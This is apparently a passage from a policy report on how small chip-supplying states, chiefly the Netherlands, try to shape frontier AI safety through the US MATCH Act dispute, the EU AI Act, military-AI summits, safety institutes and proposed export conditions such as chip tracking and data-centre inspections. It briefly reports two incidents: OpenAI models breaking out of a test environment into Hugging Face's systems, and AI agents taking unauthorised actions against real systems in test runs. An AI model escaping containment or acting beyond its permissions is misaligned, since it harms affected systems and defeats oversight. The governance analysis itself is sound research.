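Officials could extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards alignment. Had the act become law on 31 December 2026, the deadline would have been 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. The United States could lift its controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. The act would expire after five years.

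The bill's sponsors see the deadline as a bargaining tool. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office, argues that it would support American diplomats and put American and allied companies on an equal footing. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes it as the end of a grace period in which the United States restricted its own companies first and gave the Dutch and Japanese time to follow. A company that defied the new rules could in theory be fined, have its assets seized and lose access to American technology.

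In the earlier talks, American officials could choose whether to use the FDPR. The bill would require them to use it, which makes the threat more credible because an official who valued the alliance could no longer hold it back indefinitely. Officials would still have some discretion in practice. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to decide how aggressively to apply the law, and notes that Trump wants good relations with President Xi Jinping of China.

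### How much ASML has at stake

ASML depends less on China in 2026 than it did in 2025. China accounted for 33 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China*. The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026) reports that China's share of machine sales alone fell from 36 per cent in the last quarter of 2025 to 19 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

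ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026. *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* (Quell, 2026) reports record third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion, driven by demand for AI, and a net profit of €5 billion, more than double the year before. A fifth of those sales would be about €2.3 billion. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) cites an estimate that the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

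ASML could survive that loss while demand elsewhere is this strong. This helps the Dutch withstand pressure from China, but it also gives the United States reason to think they will eventually accept the bill. The company's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has instead argued publicly that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own machines faster.

The Netherlands could also suffer from obeying the United States. Reiners thinks that if ASML stopped servicing machines in China, Beijing might punish the Netherlands to discourage other countries from following Washington. EU backing could help more against such retaliation than against the American bill, since member states are already becoming tougher on China.

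### From April to December 2026

A bipartisan group introduced the bill in the House on 2 April. A later version dropped some of its restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. That version kept the nationwide ban on DUV immersion machines, the restriction that mattered most to ASML.

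Van Gerven (2026) reported in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls* that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to meet Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and members of Congress. Sjoerdsma called it "exceptional" to take Dutch concerns directly to Congress. Around the same time, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip supply chains, so it was cooperating with Washington while opposing the bill.

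Reiners writes that the bill looked unlikely to pass until a scandal in November over Nvidia chips smuggled to China. The scandal weakened Nvidia's influence in Washington and strengthened supporters of tougher controls. Congressional leaders then planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century.

The Dutch objections became sharper. The foreign ministry called the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 November Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the cabinet was working closely with Brussels, because the bill would affect the whole EU. But the cabinet was also preparing for the bill to pass.

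On 30 November Sjoerdsma's EU counterparts took up the issue. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden as backing the Dutch. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own stake in the bill because Zeiss and Trumpf are based there. Zeiss warned that the bill would burden European companies disproportionately.

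Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." He added that European controls were effective, with "no leakage", and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". The Commission was thus disputing the method more than the goal. dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) also reported that the EU shared the American security aim but warned against coercive measures.

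Two days later in Paris, Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and promised to raise it with the Americans at the G20 summit in Miami. Macron, without naming the United States, said that Europe "must show solidarity" when a member comes under economic pressure (Chen, 2026, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*).

None of this stopped the bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add the bill to the defence package. Negotiators had softened the servicing rule from a complete ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines.

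Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said the MATCH Act was too broad and might not make it into the defence bill. If lawmakers could not amend it in time, they might postpone it until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported on 7 December that Senator Jim Banks wanted the export controls in the defence bill passed without delay. As of 8 December the question was open, and Sjoerdsma was due back in Washington for two days of talks.

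### Using EU tools against the bill

If the bill passed, the Dutch could ask the Commission to treat it as coercion. They would have a good case, because the bill threatens Dutch exports in order to make the Dutch government adopt particular rules. They would not have to wait for the 150 days to run out, since the instrument also covers threats.

The United States would answer that it was protecting its security and had offered talks first. Under the EU regulation, the Commission must consider whether the foreign government has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and whether it tried in good faith to settle the matter. The Commission has also said that it shares the American aim, which would make coercion harder to argue. Even if the Commission opened a case as soon as the act became law, the procedure is slow, and the American deadline could pass before it produced any countermeasures.

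The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws. In 2018 the EU extended it to renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large European companies left Iran anyway because they feared losing access to the American market. ASML would be in a worse position than most of them, since the United States could block the supply of parts it needs. If the EU ordered ASML to ignore American law, the company might face a European fine for refusing or lose access to its light source for complying.

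### European backing and American objections

Three changes could count as successes for the bill's opponents, but Europe's part in each is uncertain. Reuters credits both allies and American technology companies with the removal of some restrictions. American companies have lobbyists, factories and voters in the United States, so the Dutch may have benefited from an objection that would have succeeded without them. The DUV ban survived, which suggests that lawmakers gave less weight to the specifically Dutch complaint.

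The softer servicing rule is closer to what the Dutch wanted, and it became public four days after the EU ministers met. But Faisal gives no reason for the change, and negotiators may have agreed to it before the meeting. The rule would also give American officials the final decision, so it would help ASML's business more than Dutch sovereignty.

The possible delay has the clearest American cause. US Senator Gallego publicly suggested it, and neither the Dutch nor the EU has a vote in Congress. His complaint that the bill is too broad resembles theirs, and Dutch lobbying may have helped to spread it. But crediting the EU with a delay would require evidence that Gallego or a colleague changed position after hearing from Europeans.

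The bill's revival supports the same conclusion. European opposition was public from June and had support at the highest level, but a scandal about an American company affected the bill more in a few weeks than that opposition had in months. The bill's progress has so far depended mainly on politics in Washington.

European backing got the Dutch complaint a direct hearing with Greer and turned a dispute with one small state into one with the EU. It may also have made the Dutch government more willing to refuse in public than it was in 2023, though the bill would also require more than the Biden administration requested. The case for European influence would be stronger if the final text gave allies more time or exempted countries whose controls the United States already accepts.

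Members have so far agreed to defend ASML's right to sell, which benefits Germany's suppliers as well as the Dutch treasury. Reiners adds that Europe benefits from Chinese competition with the American companies that keep their best models closed, so it has little interest in crippling Chinese AI. To support a Dutch plan to withhold machines until American developers accepted a safety rule, the same governments would have to give up sales and risk American retaliation. Some might agree if they wanted the rule badly enough, but their support over the MATCH Act does not show that they would.

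## How small states have shaped AI safety rules by diplomacy and law

Small states can also try to influence frontier AI without threatening to withhold anything. They can propose a standard, chair the talks about it, or write it into their own law. Some of these efforts have produced binding rules for developers, which none of the disputes over chips has done.

### Why small states turn to institutions

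In *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969), the political scientist Robert Keohane classified states by what their leaders believe the state can achieve. Leaders of a middle power believe it cannot change the international system alone but might do so in a small group or through an institution. Leaders of a small power believe it cannot do so even in a small group. Keohane thought small powers could still use international organisations to spread attitudes that favour them.

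Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2017), in *Small State Foreign Policy*, explain that international organisations appeal to small states because they narrow the gap in power between members, reduce the resources diplomacy requires and restrain large states. But small states share few interests beyond those that come from their size, so they don't naturally form coalitions.

Ingebritsen (2006) argues in *Scandinavia in World Politics* that the Nordic countries have become norm entrepreneurs because they have the legitimacy and the domestic politics for it. According to Björkdahl (2008), Sweden, for example, used framing, agenda-setting and its turn in the EU presidency to persuade the EU to make conflict prevention part of its policy. EU leaders adopted a conflict prevention programme in June 2001.

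The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described in 1998 how norms spread. Norm entrepreneurs, the people who promote a new norm, first persuade a few governments. If enough governments accept it, others follow quickly because they want to belong or to look respectable, and eventually nobody questions it. The turning point rarely comes before about a third of all states have joined. It also matters which states join, because the norm would fail in its purpose without certain critical ones. For example, about 60 states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by December. The United States stayed out, but Britain and France, which had both produced landmines, came to support the ban that year.

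Panke (2008), in *The Influence of Small States in the EU*, looks at ordinary lawmaking. Small members have fewer votes and fewer experts in Brussels, but they can compensate by forming regional groups, contacting the Commission before it publishes a draft, concentrating on a few issues and acting as impartial mediators. Panke counts 19 of the 27 members at the time as small because they had fewer votes than average. The Netherlands was just above the average, so it should find these tactics somewhat easier to use.

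These theories predict that a small state will do best if it has expertise, makes its proposal early, keeps to a narrow subject and has a reputation as an honest broker. Timing may matter most in AI. *Small states, great power?* (Long, 2017) cites research suggesting that Latin American governments can shape the agenda while the United States is busy elsewhere, then offer their own solutions when its attention returns. The United States has paid close attention to frontier AI since about 2023, so a small state that started later probably missed the easiest period.

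### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, is the strongest set of rules that any of these states has helped to write. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Since August 2025, every provider of such a model has had to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

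Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. They must test the models, including through simulated attacks, and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists loss of human control and harmful manipulation among the risks they must address.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is

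training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable values in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same data would need about 6.6 × 10^24 and fall below it. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the number suggests, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers just as capable.

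About 3,200 of Nvidia's H100 processors, running at a realistic speed, could reach the threshold in three months. The law uses compute to decide which developers have the most obligations, but it doesn't give the EU any control over the processors.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a provider can meet its duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Because signing is voluntary, the most detailed rules bind only the companies that signed. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that following the code does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act. Only an official harmonised standard can do that, and none exists yet for these models.

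### What smaller members argued for

In October 2020, before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Denmark led 14 governments, including the Dutch, in a joint paper on AI. They wanted the EU to rely on voluntary measures where possible and to call an AI system high-risk only on objective grounds. The final law mostly did not follow their preference for voluntary measures. It does limit its strictest requirements for AI systems to certain uses, but the Commission had already announced a risk-based approach in February 2020.

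The EU presidency, which rotates every six months, gave several small members more direct influence. Slovenia held it in late 2021 and inserted the first article on general-purpose AI into the Council's draft. Under that article, putting such a system on the market would not by itself bring it under the law. A year later the Czech presidency got governments to agree instead that some requirements should apply to these systems, though it left the details for later.

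ChatGPT's release then led the European Parliament to demand duties for the underlying models, while France, Germany and Italy proposed in November 2023 that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Spain, which held the presidency of the EU Council, negotiated a compromise with two levels of duties that December. Belgium took over the presidency in January 2024 and won the approval of all 27 governments within weeks.

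These events support Björkdahl's view that the presidency helps a small state, but only to a limited extent. Slovenia benefited from proposing its text early, when few people cared about general-purpose models, but the text did not survive once the large states and Parliament took an interest. Belgium brokered a deal effectively, but others had mostly settled its content. There is little public evidence that the Dutch government was responsible for the 10^25 threshold or the testing duty.

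Some smaller members later wanted to delay the law. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules confusing in June 2025 and asked for a pause, and the Czech and Polish governments were sympathetic. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, but kept the timetable for general-purpose models. France, Germany and many companies had also asked for relief, so the small states may have made little difference.

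RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025) gives Ireland as another example, because the country used a treaty right to opt out of part of the Act. The exemption covers police use of biometric systems and similar matters. It does not affect the duties of OpenAI or Google, although both have their European headquarters in Dublin.

### Enforcement since August 2026

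On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and fine the provider. It can also require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Companies that build on a model can file complaints about its provider, and whistleblowers can use a confidential channel.

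The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

Staffing may limit how much of this power the Commission can use. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance.

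In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. It is unclear whether the break-in met the Act's definition of a serious incident, which requires certain kinds of harm. If it did, OpenAI already had a duty to report it, but the European Commission could not yet punish a failure to report.

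The Act has changed what developers write down and disclose. It is harder to tell whether it has changed the models, because the leading developers that signed the code already had safety policies and testing teams. Schwab and colleagues present two views. In the first, a developer can sell the same model everywhere and merely add paperwork for Europe. In the second, the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so building a less safe version for other markets would be expensive. The second view is more convincing for measures such as protection against theft, because securing a model in Europe does little good if the same files are exposed in California.

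The Act counts as a changed safety rule, the third of the four results on the scale of influence used here. Developers accept its duties because they want to sell in the EU, not because of the small members' role in making chips. The Dutch government does not seem to have mentioned ASML's machines in the negotiations, and the Netherlands contributed to this result as one member among 27.

### The military AI summits

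In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea, two of the three states with chip chokepoints, held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Its statement called for the responsible use of military AI but created no legal obligations.

| Summit | Governments supporting the final statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
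| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

Israel attended in The Hague but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul about 30 of the governments present, including China's, declined to support a more detailed "blueprint for action", which called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Spain 85 countries attended, but fewer than half accepted a list of 20 principles. Those that did included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, Ukraine and the two founders.

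REAIM's founders followed much of the advice in the literature on small states. They acted early, chose a narrow subject, and shared hosting with Singapore, Kenya and Britain in 2024. They also brought the subject to the United Nations, where 159 countries voted for their resolution in December 2024 and only Russia and North Korea voted against it.

Even so, the norm did not spread as Finnemore and Sikkink's account might suggest. About 60 governments, nearly a third of the world's total, supported it at first, which is close to the usual turning point, but three years later only 18 per cent did. The loss of the two critical states matters more than the fall in numbers, because a norm on advanced military AI has much less effect without the two countries that lead in it. A landmine ban, by contrast, can save lives without the United States because many other armies used landmines.

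The statements also became more specific, which may have led some governments not to sign. The fall in signatures therefore does not prove that governments cared less about the subject. It suggests that many governments signed the early statements because those statements required so little of them.

Frontier developers meanwhile moved towards military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. A few weeks after the summit in Spain, Anthropic and the US Defense Department were in open dispute about fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The dispute was over a contract and American politics, and REAIM had no visible part in it.

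There is also no sign that the founders used their chip industries to win signatures. The Hague summit took place less than three weeks after the Dutch agreed to restrict DUV exports to China. China still signed, so the restrictions had not made the Netherlands unacceptable as a host. But the Dutch apparently did not ask the United States for anything on military AI in return for the export controls, even though Washington badly wanted their cooperation.

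### The company commitments in Seoul

In May 2024 South Korea and Britain hosted a summit on AI safety in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the Korean companies Naver and Samsung.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company could not stay below them, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. A company that kept this last promise in a serious case would be accepting a limit on development, which is the strongest result on the scale, though the company would have set that limit itself.

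By early 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit, so at most nine frameworks were a response to it. xAI had only a draft ready in time for Paris and adopted a final version that August.

Publishing a framework was easier than keeping to it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later. A group of 60 British members of parliament accused the company of breaking its commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and no longer promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell short, arguing that stopping alone would help nobody if its competitors continued. The Seoul commitments had no inspector and no penalty, so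 the companies could revise the thresholds themselves.

The Seoul commitments may have had more effect by giving lawmakers something to copy. The EU code of practice requires signatories to maintain a safety framework, and a California law passed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish one. Both might have included these requirements without the Seoul commitments, since the leading companies had already invented the format. But a legislature can more easily require a document that most of the industry has already promised to write.

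South Korea deserves only part of the credit, because Britain began the series of summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and shared responsibility for this one. Samsung signed as a developer of AI models, not as a supplier of memory. The South Korean government asked SK hynix's customers at the summit for a voluntary promise. Nvidia, which joined later, depends on Korean HBM, but nobody made its supply conditional on a safety framework.

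### The safety institutes and Singapore

The Seoul summit also led to a network of government bodies that study advanced AI. It began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name, as the American institute had already done, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

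The membership shows that a chip industry is neither necessary nor sufficient for a seat. Kenya and Singapore have seats without controlling a comparable chokepoint. Taiwan has a chip industry but no seat, because few governments recognise it. The Netherlands takes part only through the EU. South Korea's chip industry may still have added to its standing.

Members have tested models together and compared their methods. In one exercise led by Singapore, they tested the safeguards of two openly available models in ten languages, including Korean, Malay and Kiswahili, and found the safeguards somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Multilingual testing is the kind of narrow expertise that, according to the theories, small states should develop. Large developers test mostly in English, while a small multilingual country has a reason to test in other languages and the staff to do it.

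Testing an available model is much easier than getting access to one before release. Britain's institute has had pre-release access to several frontier models, but only because the companies agreed. According to Schwab and colleagues, 11 of the jurisdictions they studied have an evaluation body, and only the EU's can act on what it finds. The others can publish a worrying result or tell the developer. That can still be valuable. In July 2026, for example, the British institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people 19 times during ten of its test runs.

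Singapore has done the most to make itself a broker. It offers a testing toolkit called AI Verify and worked with Rwanda to publish a guide to AI policy for small states. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and other countries, who agreed on research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. RSIS says Singapore can play this role partly because it hosts both American and Chinese technology companies and avoids choosing between them.

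Tran argues that such a broker might be useful because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so trust has to come from tests and audits. Drug regulators similarly approve medicines based on trials, without knowing exactly how the medicines work. But neither the United States nor China has yet asked Singapore to test its frontier models. AI Verify is voluntary, and the Singapore Consensus does not bind researchers.

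The network and Singapore's initiatives have mostly achieved the first result on the scale, a seat in talks. Singapore's case also suggests that coercion makes it harder for a state to act as a broker. A state that had just stopped deliveries to American companies would have more trouble persuading them to hand over a model for neutral testing.

### South Korea's AI law

South Korea's parliament passed a general law on AI in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and label realistic artificial images. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life and have a system for managing safety incidents.

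The government set the threshold for that last group at 10^26 calculations, ten times the European one, and added further conditions. Llama 3.1 would be covered in Europe but not in South Korea. When the law took effect, Korean officials reportedly said that no existing model met all the conditions. The number of models above 10^26 is bound to grow, so the duty could become more important without any change in the law.

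The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That sum is negligible for a frontier developer, though the developer might care about its reputation in a market where many people pay for its products.

Schwab and colleagues nevertheless find that South Korea and the EU are the only two jurisdictions in their study where a general law obliges model providers to assess risk. They count Article 30 of the Korean law as a binding testing duty on developers in one passage, but write elsewhere that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty. The second reading seems right, because under Article 30 companies are only asked to make an effort to get certain systems certified. The law does not mention risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

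There is no public evidence that South Korea's AI law has made a frontier developer change how it trains or tests a model, or that the country's position in memory chips has strengthened the law. In the 2025 trade talks, the United States pressed South Korea over its digital rules, and South Korea promised that its laws on online services would not discriminate against American companies. The promise does not mention AI safety, but American developers could cite it to object if South Korea ever makes the AI law much stricter.

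### Rules where no frontier developer is based

The policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that such laws can do much. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that enforcement of the EU AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that no international agreement can bind a US government determined to control its own AI industry. European technology rules used to spread abroad partly because few politicians elsewhere cared about them, but many now care about AI rules. Leicht concludes that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people and companies use AI models.

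A study of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, South Korea and Taiwan, finds that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow companies to assess themselves. Taiwan has asked its authorities to classify AI risks in 15 fields, but it imposes no binding testing duty on developers. Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would impose stricter duties, but none has passed. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study has adopted the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models by name, so the European norm has not yet spread far.

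But the study measures what laws require, and companies sometimes follow non-binding guidance. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which favours the EU in comparisons. They stopped collecting data on 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could fine anyone.

Leicht's argument is strongest on international agreements, as the American absence from the last REAIM statement suggests. It is weaker on the EU, where the rules for general-purpose models started on time and most leading developers signed the code. The United States could still make enforcement expensive. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules harmed American technology companies, so the Commission may hesitate to fine one of those companies heavily.

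A country can govern the use of AI without a chokepoint, by setting conditions for the models that its hospitals, banks or citizens use. But it has much less control over a model that an American developer never sells abroad and runs only for its own research, even if that model is the company's most dangerous.

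## Attaching AI safety conditions to chip and equipment exports

A developer that keeps a model for its own use can ignore foreign rules on selling AI, but it still needs chips to train the model. A supplier state could therefore make export licences depend on a safety rule. Courts might not accept a condition like the earlier example, in which TSMC would make processors only for developers that allow outside testing. Even a lawful condition would be hard to apply, because the company that buys a chipmaking machine is not the one that trains the model.

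### From the machine to the model

ASML sells the machine to TSMC, which makes processors for Nvidia. Nvidia sells the processors to a server maker such as Foxconn. The server maker supplies a cloud company, which rents computing power to a developer. That puts four firms between ASML and the developer, or fewer if one company does several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs its own AI processors, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so TSMC may be the only major firm between it and ASML.

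The licence would bind ASML, and it would bind TSMC through its promises as the buyer. TSMC would then have to write the condition into its contracts with Nvidia, Nvidia into its contracts with server makers, and so on. If a developer broke the condition, the Dutch government could refuse to license TSMC's next machine, but that would hurt every company that buys chips from TSMC. TSMC might put pressure on Nvidia, though it would be very unlikely to stop supplying one of its largest customers because one tenant of a cloud company had skipped a test.

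Timing is another difficulty, because a lithography machine works for many years while developers release new models every few months. A condition on one sale therefore gives a government much less leverage after delivery. Governments have more continuous control over goods that customers need repeatedly, such as spare parts and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). South Korea is also one firm closer to the developer in the supply chain than the Netherlands, since SK hynix sells HBM to Nvidia. The AI servers that Taiwan plans to license are closer still, with only the cloud company between the server maker and the developer.

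*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests attaching the condition to countries instead of companies. Countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI, and each government would enforce the rules on its own developers. Belfield argues that suppliers are few enough for this to work. Each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

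That approach suits processors better than lithography machines. The Netherlands exports most of its EUV machines to Taiwan and South Korea, and certifying Taiwan's AI laws would not change how an American developer tests its models. Taiwan, which ships processors and servers to the United States, could apply the condition more directly.

The table shows how far each possible condition would have to travel from ASML.

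| Condition | Who must comply | Who could check | Firms between ASML and those who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting where chips go | Chip designers, server makers, cloud companies | Export officials, using serial numbers and customs records | 1 to 3 |
| Location checks in chips | Chip designers, and owners who must leave the checks on | The designer or a government agency | 1 to 3 |
| Data centre inspection | Cloud companies | Inspectors admitted by the host government | 3 |
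| Proof of model testing | Developers | A public testing institute | 4 |
| Limit on training | Developers and cloud companies | Inspectors with access to the chips | 3 to 4 |

### Reporting and locating chips

Reporting would be the easiest condition to accept. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique number, entering it in a registry and randomly auditing who holds the chip. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would similarly require companies to tell the Commerce Department if an exported chip moved or turned up somewhere other than its licensed location, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*.

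The bill is meant to stop smuggling to China, which is also the main weakness of a paper registry, because smugglers would not report that chips had moved. Vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sell Nvidia processors that the United States has banned from export to China, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

Chips can help report their own location. In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a message and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key. The delay limits how far the chip can be from the server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip over fibre takes no more than 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away.

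There is fairly good evidence that chip tracking is feasible. Two sources told Reuters that Google already tracks its own AI chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor chips across their data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a US bill "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Foster has an interest in showing that the bill would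 work.

The bill might not lead to ping-based checks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, sensibly objects that an owner who can predict a visit can move the chips beforehand. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. In November 2026 the bill was one of three on chip security that might become part of the annual defence bill.

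A location check has a more basic limit for AI safety, because it shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. The Chip Security Act also does not require a way to switch off a chip that has moved. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, stresses this in *The Chip Security Act* in response to Nvidia's warnings about kill switches and backdoors. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, by Nellis and Martina, reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has similar suspicions and called Nvidia in for questioning. A supplier state that ran its own checks would probably meet the same distrust.

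### Inspecting large data centres

Inspectors can learn more on site, where they can compare the chips in a data centre with the registry, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work. Belfield describes a less intrusive method in which auditors send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditors learn nothing about what the chip is computing.

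Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think that a data centre with more than 100,000 processors equivalent to Nvidia's H100 would be hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty finding those with fewer than 100. A supplier state interested in frontier training could therefore concentrate on a small number of sites.

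Access to data centres is harder to get. A Dutch export licence gives Dutch officials no right to enter one in Texas, so the condition could at most require the cloud company to admit an agreed auditor. The US government could forbid that on security grounds, especially if the site also served its armed forces.

Export rules have come close to imposing this kind of condition. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let approved cloud companies ship many chips to their foreign data centres if they met security and reporting requirements. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The United States also had many other ways to punish these companies, since most of them are based there.

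### Proof of testing and a limit on training

A testing condition would most closely resemble the safety rules that governments discuss at summits. Belfield suggests that before a large training run, a developer should submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear power plant operators do. After training, independent testers would examine the model, and a regulator could decide whether to allow its release.

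The Dutch government could rely on test results from the EU's AI Office or the UK's AI Security Institute instead of setting up its own testing team. It might simply require proof that a developer meets the duties in the EU's AI Act. Most leading developers have already signed the Act's code of practice, so the condition would mainly extend these duties to models that they never sell in Europe. But TSMC would have to know which developers use its processors, which is difficult when cloud companies rent the same processors to many customers. The condition would work best for developers with their own data centres or a long-term contract for a whole site.

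To enforce a limit on the scale of training, inspectors would have to know what the chips were computing, because the same chips can train a new model or run a finished one. According to Scher and colleagues, training with present methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does. Inspectors could therefore let a data centre keep its chips if it connected them with slower cables. This might stop working if developers found ways to train over slow connections.

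Controls built into chips could eventually replace some inspections. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls that could resist a state trying to cheat in secret. Chips would then need to be replaced or retrofitted. A government that wanted a training limit sooner would have to rely on inspectors and cameras.

### The agreement proposed by MIRI

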